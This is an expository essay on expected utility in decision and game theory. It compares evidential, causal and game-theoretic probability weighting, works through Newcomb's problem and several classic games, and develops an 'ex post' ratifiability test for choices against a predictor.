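# How game theory defines expected utility, and what follows for decisions against a predictor

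## Decision tables, probabilities and the predictor

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the result. Its central rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible result a number for how much she wants it, multiplies that number by a probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, uses the same rule.

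Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities should weight the payoffs. Game theorists use the unconditional probability of the other players' actions. Evidential decision theorists use the probability that a state holds given the agent's choice, and causal decision theorists use the probability that it would hold if she made that choice. For most everyday choices, all three give the same answer if the problem is set up carefully. They can differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice in advance, and philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969.

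### Options, states and utilities

An option is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world may be that her choice does not cause. A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state, and each cell holds the utility of taking that option in that state. For someone wondering whether to carry an umbrella, the table might look like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
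| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

If she thinks rain is 30% likely, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7 and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should leave it. If she thinks rain is 40% likely, carrying it has 6.6 and leaving it has 6, so she should carry it.

Utilities, such as the 6 for a dry but encumbered walk, are standardly measured with lotteries, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, the utility of Bangkok is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between those two that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75. The endpoints are a matter of convention.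 With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, and her choices would be the same. One person's 4 therefore can't be compared with another person's 4, even when a table holds the payoffs of both.

Sometimes the agent can do without probabilities. One option dominates another when it does better in every column, and then it seems she need not ask how likely the columns are. This works only if the columns really are states. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who draws up this table before an exam:

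| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying has the higher payoff in both columns, but studying helps to cause a pass. Passing is therefore not a state in the sense above, and dominance reasoning doesn't apply. If the student has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and a 20% chance when she doesn't, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

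### Three kinds of probability

The plain probability of a state S, P(S), is how likely the agent thinks S is, without assuming she takes any particular option. The probability of S given an option A, P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A). This is the share of the probability she gives to taking A in which S also holds, and it measures how strongly A would be evidence for S. A third probability, that S would hold if she were to do A, concerns what A would bring about.

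Something that is evidence for an outcome often also influences it, as studying does with passing, but it doesn't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, so the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is higher than its unconditional probability, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

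*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons to illustrate a matching difference between two ways of supposing something. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never did. If, contrary to fact, Germany had got them, he would probably have used them, and Germany might have won the war. In the first case we add the supposition to what we already believe, while in the second we imagine the world changed at one point and ask what would have followed.

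Each kind of probability gives a formula for expected utility. Write u(A, S) for the utility of option A in state S, and let Σ mean "add up over all the states":

- Plain: EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)
- Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)
- Causal: EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A, S)

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who helped found causal decision theory, attributes the first formula to Leonard Savage and the second to Richard Jeffrey (Skyrms 1990). Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the option that scores highest on the second formula. The third formula comes from a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

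Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of theories, and the third formula is one version. One problem with that formula is that there may be no fact about how a coin would land if someone flipped it, and then the probabilities of "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" need not add up to one. Lewis avoided this by building the causal facts into the columns. Each of his columns is a complete hypothesis K about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and he takes the average Σ P(K) × u(A, K), which has no "if" in its probabilities. In simple problems the versions agree. Where the columns are states that the choice does not cause, the probability that S would hold if she did A is just P(S), so the causal formula and the plain one give the same number if both use the same P.

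### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the most famous problem about prediction, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the usual version, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she began to choose, a predictor examined her and forecast what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now will change what is in it. His forecasts are right 99% of the time, and she knows all of this.

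| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's own restatement of the problem, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), gives no percentage for the predictor's accuracy. It requires only that the agent have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. It also closes a loophole by having the predictor leave the box empty if he expects her to let a random event decide her choice.

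If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty and nobody's choice is evidence about its contents. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires the same accuracy among those who take one box as among those who take two. He adds that once the agent takes her choice into account, nothing else she knows about herself, such as an initial leaning towards one box, should shift her estimate of that accuracy. She also faces the problem only once and cares only about money, with utility proportional to dollars.

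The evidential calculation uses a different pair of probabilities for each row. The probability that the million is there is 0.99 given that she takes one box, and 0.01 given that she takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Taking one box has a much higher expected utility, and it would still come out ahead with a far worse predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is r, the expected utility is 1,000,000r for taking one box and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r for taking both. The two are equal at r = 0.5005, and taking one box is better at any higher accuracy. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss, which is why Neal thinks someone could actually stage the problem with ordinary statistical forecasting.

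The causal calculation uses the same two probabilities for both rows, because the choice does not affect what is in the box. Let q be the agent's prior probability, before she decides what to do, that the box is full.

- One box: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the value of q. This is dominance again, since taking both is better in each column.

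Gardner wrote about the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and Nozick went through the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it. Eighty-nine of the letter writers favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Most of the rest thought the conditions were impossible or the predictor could not exist, and five proposed to cheat.

Nozick's restatement also has a second table for the same problem, and it is easy to be misled by it. The columns are now "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly":

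| | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Neither row dominates in the second table. With plain probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on its columns, the plain formula gives the evidential figures, 990,000 and 11,000. So the formula alone does not settle much until one knows what may count as a column. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that both camps can accept the plain formula but disagree on whether the columns must be probabilistically or causally independent of the options. If a state has to be something that the choice does not cause, the second table is ruled out, because the forecast is already made and the agent's choice makes it correct or incorrect.

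### The general table

Newcomb's problem is one way of filling in a more general table. The agent chooses Up or Down, and the predictor, whom philosophers often call the Demon, has already forecast Up or Down:

| | Prediction: Up | Prediction: Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | a | b |
| Down | c | d |

In Newcomb's problem, Up is taking one box, Down is taking both, and a, b, c and d are 1,000,000, 0, 1,001,000 and 1,000. With a predictor of accuracy r, the evidential score of Up is ra + (1 − r)b and that of Down is (1 − r)c + rd. If the agent instead uses the same probability p in both rows that the prediction was Up, then Up scores pa + (1 − p)b and Down scores pc + (1 − p)d. Up's score minus Down's is then p(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − d).

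In Newcomb's problem, a − c and b − d are both −1,000, so p drops out and a causal decision theorist can choose without assigning it a value. With other payoffs, the choice can depend on p.

### Games

In a game, the columns are the options of another player, who also has payoffs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of two friends, here called Ann and Bob, who want to meet, but neither knows which of two parties the other will go to. Party A is better, and if they don't find each other, they both go home. The first number in each cell is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's.

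| | Bob: party A | Bob: party B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: party A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: party B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A strategy is a player's plan for every situation she may face in the game. In this game it is just a choice of party, but if Bob went first and texted Ann his location, her strategy would have to cover both possible messages. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other players do. Ann's best response is to go to the same party as Bob. If she is unsure where he will be, she compares 3 times her probability that he is at A with 2 times her probability that he is at B, and party B is the better choice only if she is more than 60% confident that he will be there.

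A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Both players going to A is an equilibrium, and so is both going to B. There is a third if the players may use mixed choices, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If each player goes to A with 40% probability, going to either party is worth 1.2 to the other player, so neither gains by switching. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed choices are allowed.

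Ann's 60% is a plain probability about Bob. Now suppose a predictor who has already forecast Ann's choice takes Bob's place, and her payoffs are a = 120, b = 90, c = 130 and d = 70. (These come from another example in the same textbook, with a third option left out.) If she first thinks the two predictions equally likely, Up scores 105 and Down scores 100, so she leans towards Up. But the predictor is right 99% of the time, so once she concludes that she will choose Up, she should be 99% confident that he predicted it. Then Up scores 119.7 and Down scores 129.4. An evidential decision theorist would put the probability that he predicted Up at 99% when evaluating Up but 1% when evaluating Down, which gives 119.7 against 70.6.

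The average could use the probabilities Ann had before she settled on anything, a separate set of probabilities for each option, or, as in the ex post approach, the probabilities she has once she has chosen. Which should it use when someone has already predicted her choice?

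## How game theory defines expected utility and why it needs only plain probabilities

Game theorists had a formula for expected utility before anyone discussed Newcomb's problem, and they use it for players who cannot foresee each other's choices. Let a be one of a player's strategies, s a combination of strategies for all the other players, p(s) the probability she gives to that combination, and u(a, s) her payoff when she plays a and they play s. The expected utility of a is

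EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

This is the plain formula, with the other players' strategies as the states. When she compares a with another strategy, she changes the payoffs in the sum but keeps the same probabilities.

A standard example is the stag hunt, with which Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, introduce the subject. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each can keep after the deer, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for a hare, which either can catch alone. One hunter's payoffs are:

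| | Partner: deer | Partner: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2 | 0 |
| Hare | 1 | 1 |

If she thinks her partner is 80% likely to hunt deer, then hunting deer is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and hunting hare is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. She uses the same 0.8 in both sums, rather than one probability that he hunts deer given that she does and another given that she doesn't.

The same definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), revised in June 2025. Apart from notation, a player who chooses a is rational there when, for every alternative b,

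Σ p(s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(s) × u(b, s)

with one p on both sides. Such a strategy is a best response to p. Hunting deer is a best response whenever the hunter thinks her partner at least 50% likely to do the same.

### Rationalizable strategies

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently used best responses in 1984 to work out what players can reasonably do when they know only the payoffs and each other's rationality. They called the strategies that survive this reasoning rationalizable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a game that shows how it goes, with Ann's payoff first in each cell:

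| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

If Ann assigns a probability of 60% to right and 40% to centre, bottom is her best response, with an expected payoff of 2.4 against 1.8 for middle and 0.4 for top. But right gives Bob a lower payoff than left whatever Ann does, so it can't be his best response, whatever probabilities he assigns to her choices. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she gives right a probability of zero, and bottom then has an expected payoff of zero. Top, middle, left and centre remain. Top is a best response for Ann if she expects left, and left is a best response for Bob if he expects top. The same is true of middle and centre.

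This rests on a lemma: a strategy is not a best response to any p exactly when some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, does better against everything the others might do. The lemma requires p to be the same whichever strategy the player chooses. Suppose Bob's probabilities about Ann could change with his own choice, so that he expected bottom if he played right and middle if he played left. A large enough payoff from right against bottom could then make right the better choice, even if left did better in every row. In this game right gives him 0 everywhere, so it would still lose, but the lemma does fail for the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma below.

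Ann still has to decide how likely left is compared with centre, and the definition doesn't settle this. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey thought it shouldn't. According to Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they held that what the other players will do is an empirical question, and that a player should use whatever she knows about how they have behaved. John Harsanyi, who developed the theory of games with incomplete information, held instead that the payoffs determine what rational players should expect of each other. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, argued that this view is wrong because no plausible rule of induction leads from "she is rational" to a particular probability for her move without further evidence about her.

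### Why the probabilities stay the same from row to row

In a table like Ann and Bob's, the players choose without influencing or observing each other. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous even when they happen at different times. Bob may have chosen this morning and Ann may choose tonight, provided she hasn't learned what he did and he couldn't respond to her. To Ann, his choice is then a fact she is unsure about, and Spohn compares it to the traffic or the weather.

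The prisoner's dilemma shows what depends on this assumption. Ann's payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 4 | 1 |

If p is Ann's probability that Bob cooperates, cooperating has expected utility 3p and defecting has expected utility 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1, whatever p is. But if Ann thinks that Bob will do whatever she does, she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the dominated strategy has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore restricts the lemma to players who believe that the others' choices do not depend on their own.

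Bob's move can "depend" on Ann's in two ways. He might see her move and copy it, or he might think so much like her that he tends to reach the same decision in another room. Ann influences Bob only when he copies her. Game theorists have a way to represent that influence in the table, but they have no way to represent mere similarity.

The assumption concerns only the link between a player's own choice and the others' choices, so p can still treat the others' choices as correlated with one another. In a three-player game from the same encyclopedia entry, Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and Charles chooses x, y or z. For Charles, x gives 3 if Ann chooses up, z gives 3 if she chooses down, and y gives 2 if Ann and Bob choose up and left or down and right. He gets 0 otherwise. If he thinks each of those two pairs is 50% likely, y has an expected utility of 2, while x and z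 each have 1.5. If he had to treat Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, y would never be best, because x would score higher if up were at least as likely as down, and z would score higher otherwise.

### How a strategy can contain a response

Many games do let one player respond to another. In that case game theorists enlarge the strategies and leave the formula alone. Formally, a strategy is a function from the points where a player may have to move to the actions available there. If Bob sees Ann's choice in the prisoner's dilemma before he makes his own, he no longer has two strategies. He has four, and Ann's table becomes:

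| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy Ann | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose Ann gives 60% to "copy" and 40% to "always defect". Cooperating is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 1. Her choice influences what Bob does, but it doesn't influence which of the four strategies he has, so she can use the same probabilities for both rows. (Whether she should expect him to copy is another matter. If his payoffs mirror hers, he does better by defecting whatever he sees.)

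The same method works when the response comes from nature. Take a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 10 to her and studying costs 2. As in the earlier exam example, "pass" and "fail" can't be the columns. Instead, the columns describe how her result depends on what she does:

| | Passes either way (0.3) | Passes only if she studies (0.5) | Fails either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
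| Study | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The weights in both sums are plain probabilities. Her chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 30% if she doesn't, but she gets these figures by adding the probabilities of the columns where she passes, and she doesn't need them as weights.

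The student in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, who had a 90% chance of passing with study and 20% without, fits the same pattern. If studying never causes the student to fail, the probabilities are 20% for passing either way, 70% for passing only with study, and 10% for failing either way. With that textbook's payoffs, the plain formula gives expected utilities of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same values as the calculation with conditional probabilities.

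"Passes only if she studies" is a counterfactual, and in this example the game theorist's formula agrees with the causal one. David Lewis built his version of causal decision theory from columns of much the same kind. The two formulas still differ in where the counterfactual goes. A game theorist puts it in the description of the state, which then has an ordinary probability like any other claim about the world, so the formula needs no special probability for "S would hold if A were done".

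Some responses are hard to treat this way. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. The baker can pay to spray the smell of fresh bread outside her shop. At the start, the dieter prefers passing the bakery without buying a bun (payoff 3) to buying one (payoff 1). Standard theory holds those payoffs fixed for the whole game, so the baker should never spray. Yet such tricks often work, because the smell changes what the dieter wants. They take this as a limit of the standard notion of a strategy. A defender of that notion could treat the dieter who has smelled the bread as a separate player with his own payoffs, which would make his purchase part of a strategy again. Either way, the problem is with the payoffs, and the baker needs no new kind of probability.

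### Savage's framework

Leonard Savage set out the plain formula in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an act as a function from states to outcomes. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the function that gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg omelette if it is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in both cases.

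In this framework, the agent assigns probabilities to sets of states. An act only assigns an outcome to each state, so the formalism gives acts no way to alter probabilities. Spohn applies this to games by treating the other players' possible actions as parts of the states. The payoff table supplies the utilities, and the only thing left to add is the player's probabilities for what the others will do. On his account, game theory is a special case of decision theory in which the agent thinks of other people as decision makers too.

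Savage's acts seem to leave no room for chance, since each state completely fixes an act's outcome. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann removed that restriction in 1963 by letting an act assign a lottery to each state. Game theorists treat dice and shuffled cards similarly, and the payoff in a cell of the table is often an average over such chance events. If the student's luck on the day matters, a column can represent a state in which studying gives her a 70% chance of passing. Her payoff for studying in that column is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.

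Savage's mathematics doesn't specify which facts can serve as states. In Nozick's second table for Newcomb's problem, each option is also a function from columns to outcomes, so the framework leaves open whether states must be causally or probabilistically independent of the options. In ordinary games, the two kinds of independence coincide.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

The evidential formula uses P(S | A), which is defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it seems to require the agent to have a probability for her own option. Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that she can have one while deciding. If they are right, P(A) has no value, and the formula cannot be applied.

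Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz do really generalize Savage's decision model*, made it a general principle that no adequate model of a decision contains probabilities for the acts. His first argument is that these probabilities would not affect the choice. An agent considers what she expects to result from each act and how much she likes those results, then takes the act she likes best, however likely she was to take it. Nobody could infer her act probabilities from her choices or preferences, and Spohn argues that decision models should contain only attitudes that can be inferred this way. He concludes that Jeffrey's theory, in which acts have probabilities like everything else, is inadequate.

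Bets provide another argument. We can usually find out how probable someone thinks something is by asking at what odds she would bet on it. But if a woman is about to leave her umbrella behind and we offer her a bet that pays $1,000 if she carries it, she'll accept the bet and carry the umbrella, so her willingness to bet reflects the size of the prize.

Levi's best-known argument, that deliberation crowds out prediction, concerns the options themselves. Suppose the woman is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out that leaving the umbrella is best. She can then be certain that she won't carry it. But Levi thought that an act she has ruled out is no longer one of her options, so the rule "take the best option" would have only one option to apply to.

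I don't think these arguments settle the matter, and the reason is different in each case.

Offering the woman $1,000 is a bad way to measure her opinion about what she will do, because the offer changes that opinion. But she may still have had one before the offer. People who nearly always order the fish can be fairly sure, while still reading the menu, that they will order it again. Contrary to Levi, a person can be certain that she won't do something and still be able to do it. For example, a person on a balcony is normally certain that she won't jump, though nothing prevents her from jumping.

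Skyrms answered the charge that act probabilities are idle by using them in his model of deliberation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the model, a player starts out unsure what she will do. She calculates expected utilities, treats the results as information about her eventual choice, adjusts her probabilities and calculates again.

An evidential decision theorist could also accept the thesis and keep her formula by taking P(S | A) as basic instead of defining it as P(S and A) / P(A). In Newcomb's problem, the 99% comes from the predictor's record with other people, and the evidential calculation never uses the agent's probability of taking one box. The thesis also doesn't establish the plain formula, because a theory could give the agent a separate set of probabilities for each option and no probabilities for the options themselves.

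Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that the principle is better read as covering only acts the agent can perform now, not acts she will be able to perform only later. On that reading, a player may still have probabilities for her own later moves in a game. Game theorists have not needed to settle whether a player has probabilities for her own acts. Harsanyi's models give each player beliefs only about the others, while Aumann's also give her probabilities for her own acts.

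### What players learn during a game

Sequential games look like a counterexample to the claim that plain probabilities are enough, because players in them constantly use conditional ones. Suppose Ann can stay out of a game, in which case she and Bob get 2 each, or come in. If she comes in, they choose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
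| Ann: bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Before the game, Bob assigns 50% to her staying out, 30% to her coming in and playing top, and 20% to her coming in and playing bottom. When he sees her come in, he divides the last two probabilities by their total of 50%, which gives 60% for top and 40% for bottom. His expected utility is then 0.6 for left and 1.2 for right.

Bob has conditioned on something he observed. Write h for everything a player has seen so far. Her expected utility at that point is

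EU(a, given h) = Σ p(s | h) × u(a, s)

and h is the same whichever a she is evaluating. Bob knows that Ann came in, and he uses 60% and 40% for both left and right. An evidential decision theorist conditions on a itself, which the agent has not observed and may never do. She gets new weights in every row. The player's own earlier moves belong in h too. She may even learn something about herself from them, but they are over, and they bear equally on everything she can do next.

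Bob might also draw a conclusion from Ann's choice to come in. She gave up a certain 2, and bottom can give her at most 1. If she is rational, she must be planning to play top and must think Bob is at least two-thirds likely to play left. Bob then assigns probability one to top, and left becomes his best response. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. Ann's first move becomes a kind of signal, but she can still evaluate it with plain probabilities, because "Bob plays left if I come in" is part of one of his strategies.

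The claim is harder to defend when players forget. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein invented an absent-minded driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell whether he has already passed the other one. If he must plan without randomising, his best plan is to drive past both, for a payoff of 1.

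When he reaches an exit, he reasons that a driver with this plan is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave. But if he leaves whenever he reaches an exit, he never gets to the second one, so he should be certain that he is at the first, where leaving is worth 0. His choice is evidence about where he is, and no single p seems right for evaluating it. Games of this kind fall outside the usual theory, which assumes that players remember their own moves. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that for players who do remember, a plan is best at the outset exactly when each step is best at the point where they take it.

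### Moves that nobody expected

You can condition on an observation only if its prior probability was above zero. If Bob was certain that Ann would stay out and she comes in, conditioning on her move would mean dividing by zero. Yet game theorists need to know what he would do then, because Ann's decision to stay out may depend on it.

Game theorists have several ways to supply the missing beliefs. One is to give a player a ranked list of probability distributions. He uses the first until an event occurs that has probability zero under it, and then uses the next. Another, due to Robert Stalnaker, is a selection function, which assigns to each point in the game the situation the players would be in if they reached it. In that situation, the players must reach the point, and their strategies from then on must be unchanged. If they actually reach the point, the selected situation must be the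 actual one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which Ann, then Bob, then Ann again can stop or continue. If they always continue, both get 3, and each would be right to continue if sure that the other will. But suppose Ann stops at once because she knows that Bob would stop next. Bob would stop because Ann's continuing would surprise him so much that he would no longer be sure what she would do at the end, though she would in fact continue. Both players choose rationally given the beliefs they have or would have, but they miss the best result.

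Aumann had proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality rules this out. He judged Bob's plan by what Bob knows at the start, including that his turn will never come, whereas Stalnaker judged it by what Bob would believe if his turn did come. Beckmann (2005) argues in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* that only Stalnaker's approach is rich enough to justify what players do by what they would believe in situations that don't arise.

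Plain probabilities formed before the game therefore don't describe everything in it. Players also need beliefs about what the others would do after a surprising move, and some of these beliefs are counterfactual. But Bob would use the same beliefs to evaluate both stopping and continuing.

For the same reason, Ann's strategy has to include her last move even if she stops the game at her first. Nobody would normally call that last move part of her plan. Rubinstein suggested reading it as Bob's belief about what she would do, which makes better sense of its role. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen point out that in a game with several opponents, this reading forces all of them to have the same belief about her.

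### Which plain probabilities?

A predictor's forecast looks much like another player's hidden move. The agent can make the possible forecasts the columns and use the same p for every row, as the definition requires.

In an ordinary game, however, Ann's choice neither influences Bob's nor gives her evidence about it, so she can work out p before she decides and it will be the same afterwards. Against a predictor, her choice still doesn't influence the prediction, but it gives her strong evidence about it.

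The definition already allows for a p that shifts in this way. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ann and Bob each get 3 if Ann plays up and Bob plays left, 1 if Ann plays down and Bob plays right, and nothing otherwise. In the model, Ann's probability for left is 1/2 if she has chosen up and 1/6 if she has chosen down. If she has chosen up, up has an expected utility of 3/2 and down has 1/2. If she has chosen down, down has 5/6 and up has 1/2. In each case she uses the same p to evaluate both strategies, and her choice is rational given that p.

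The problem is sharper under Spohn's principle that Ann cannot have a probability for her own act while she is deciding, because any prior probability for the forecast implies one. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time about people who choose Up and about people who choose Down, and let x be Ann's probability that she will choose Up. Her probability that he forecast Up is then 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), or 0.01 + 0.98x. If she gives a forecast of Up a probability of 50%, x must also be 50%.

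In the earlier example with payoffs of 120, 90, 130 and 70, Up is better if p is below two-thirds and Down is better if p is above it. The definition requires Ann to use the same p for both options, but it doesn't specify whether p should be her prior 50%, the 99% she has after choosing Up or the 1% she has after choosing Down.

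## The ex post approach

In the ex post approach, an agent evaluates each option using the probabilities she would have after choosing it.

To test an option a, the agent supposes that she has chosen it and works out how likely each state then is. She uses those probabilities to score a and all of its alternatives, and a passes if none of them scores higher. In symbols, a passes if, for every alternative b,

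Σ P(S | a) × u(a, S) ≥ Σ P(S | a) × u(b, S)

The left side is the evidential expected utility of a. The right side weights b's payoffs by P(S | a) too, because the ex post test keeps the probability the same on both sides, as game theory does with p. The right side is therefore not the evidential expected utility of b, which would weight b's payoffs by P(S | b). To test b, the agent makes a second comparison, with P(S | b) on both sides.

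An example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows why an agent might prefer these probabilities to her prior ones. A white box contains either a million dollars or one dollar, which she thinks equally likely, so by her prior probabilities the box is worth $500,000.50, far more than a second, black box could contain. But a predictor filled the boxes, and choosing the white box would reveal that he almost certainly put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black one. If her remaining doubt is small enough, she will prefer the black box as soon as she has chosen the white one.

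Economists often use "ex post" for the stage after all uncertainty is resolved. In the ex post test, the agent has chosen but hasn't yet seen the state. Someone who thinks rain is 40% likely and carries an umbrella passes the test, because her choice tells her nothing about the weather and carrying the umbrella scores 6.6, against 6 for leaving it at home. If the day stays dry, an economist could still say that she would have done better, ex post, to leave it at home. The stage in the test is closer to what economists call "interim", when a player knows her own information but not everyone else's.

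### The test in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent chooses one box. She is then 99% confident that the million is there, and she uses that figure for both options:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

Taking both boxes scores higher, so one box fails. Now suppose she chooses both. She is then only 1% confident that the million is there:

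- One box: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Both boxes passes. The four results fit in a small table:

| | After choosing one box | After choosing both |
|---|---|---|
| Score of one box | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Score of both boxes | 991,000 | 11,000 |

In the ex post test, the agent compares the two numbers in a column. An evidential decision theorist accepts all four numbers but compares the top left (990,000) with the bottom right (11,000). An agent who takes the option that passes the test therefore expects to end up much poorer, which evidential decision theorists count as an objection to that option.

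The same disagreement can arise in a game without a predictor. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, has a game with these payoffs, Ann's first:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Ann: bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Ann can't influence Bob, but she is sure that he has worked out what she will do and chosen his best response. An evidential decision theorist in her place would play top, because Bob's best response to top is left, which gives her 3, while his best response to bottom is right, which gives her 2. But top fails the ex post test, because after choosing it Ann is sure that Bob has chosen left, and bottom would give her 10 against left instead of 3. Bottom passes, because after choosing it she is sure that Bob has chosen right, and top would give her 0 against right instead of 2. Bottom and right also form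 the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Harper uses the same probabilities in both rows because neither player's choice affects the chances of what the other will do. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob has either a 30% or an 80% chance of playing left. Assuming that she will play top may make the 80% hypothesis more credible. But because the players move independently, his chance of playing left under either hypothesis is the same whatever she does. So once she has taken her choice into account as evidence, only the payoffs change when she considers the other row.

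### A shortcut for accurate predictors

In the general table, the payoffs are a and b for Up and c and d for Down, and the left column holds the prediction Up. The predictor is right about Up in cell a and right about Down in cell d. If his accuracy is r, Up passes when

r(a − c) + (1 − r)(b − d) ≥ 0

When r is close to 1, the first term nearly always determines whether an option passes. An option then passes if its payoff when correctly predicted is the highest in its column, so Up passes if a is higher than c, and Down passes if d is higher than b. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box fails because it pays $1,000,000 when correctly predicted, while taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 in the same column. Taking both boxes passes because it pays $1,000 when correctly predicted, while taking one box pays $0 in that column.

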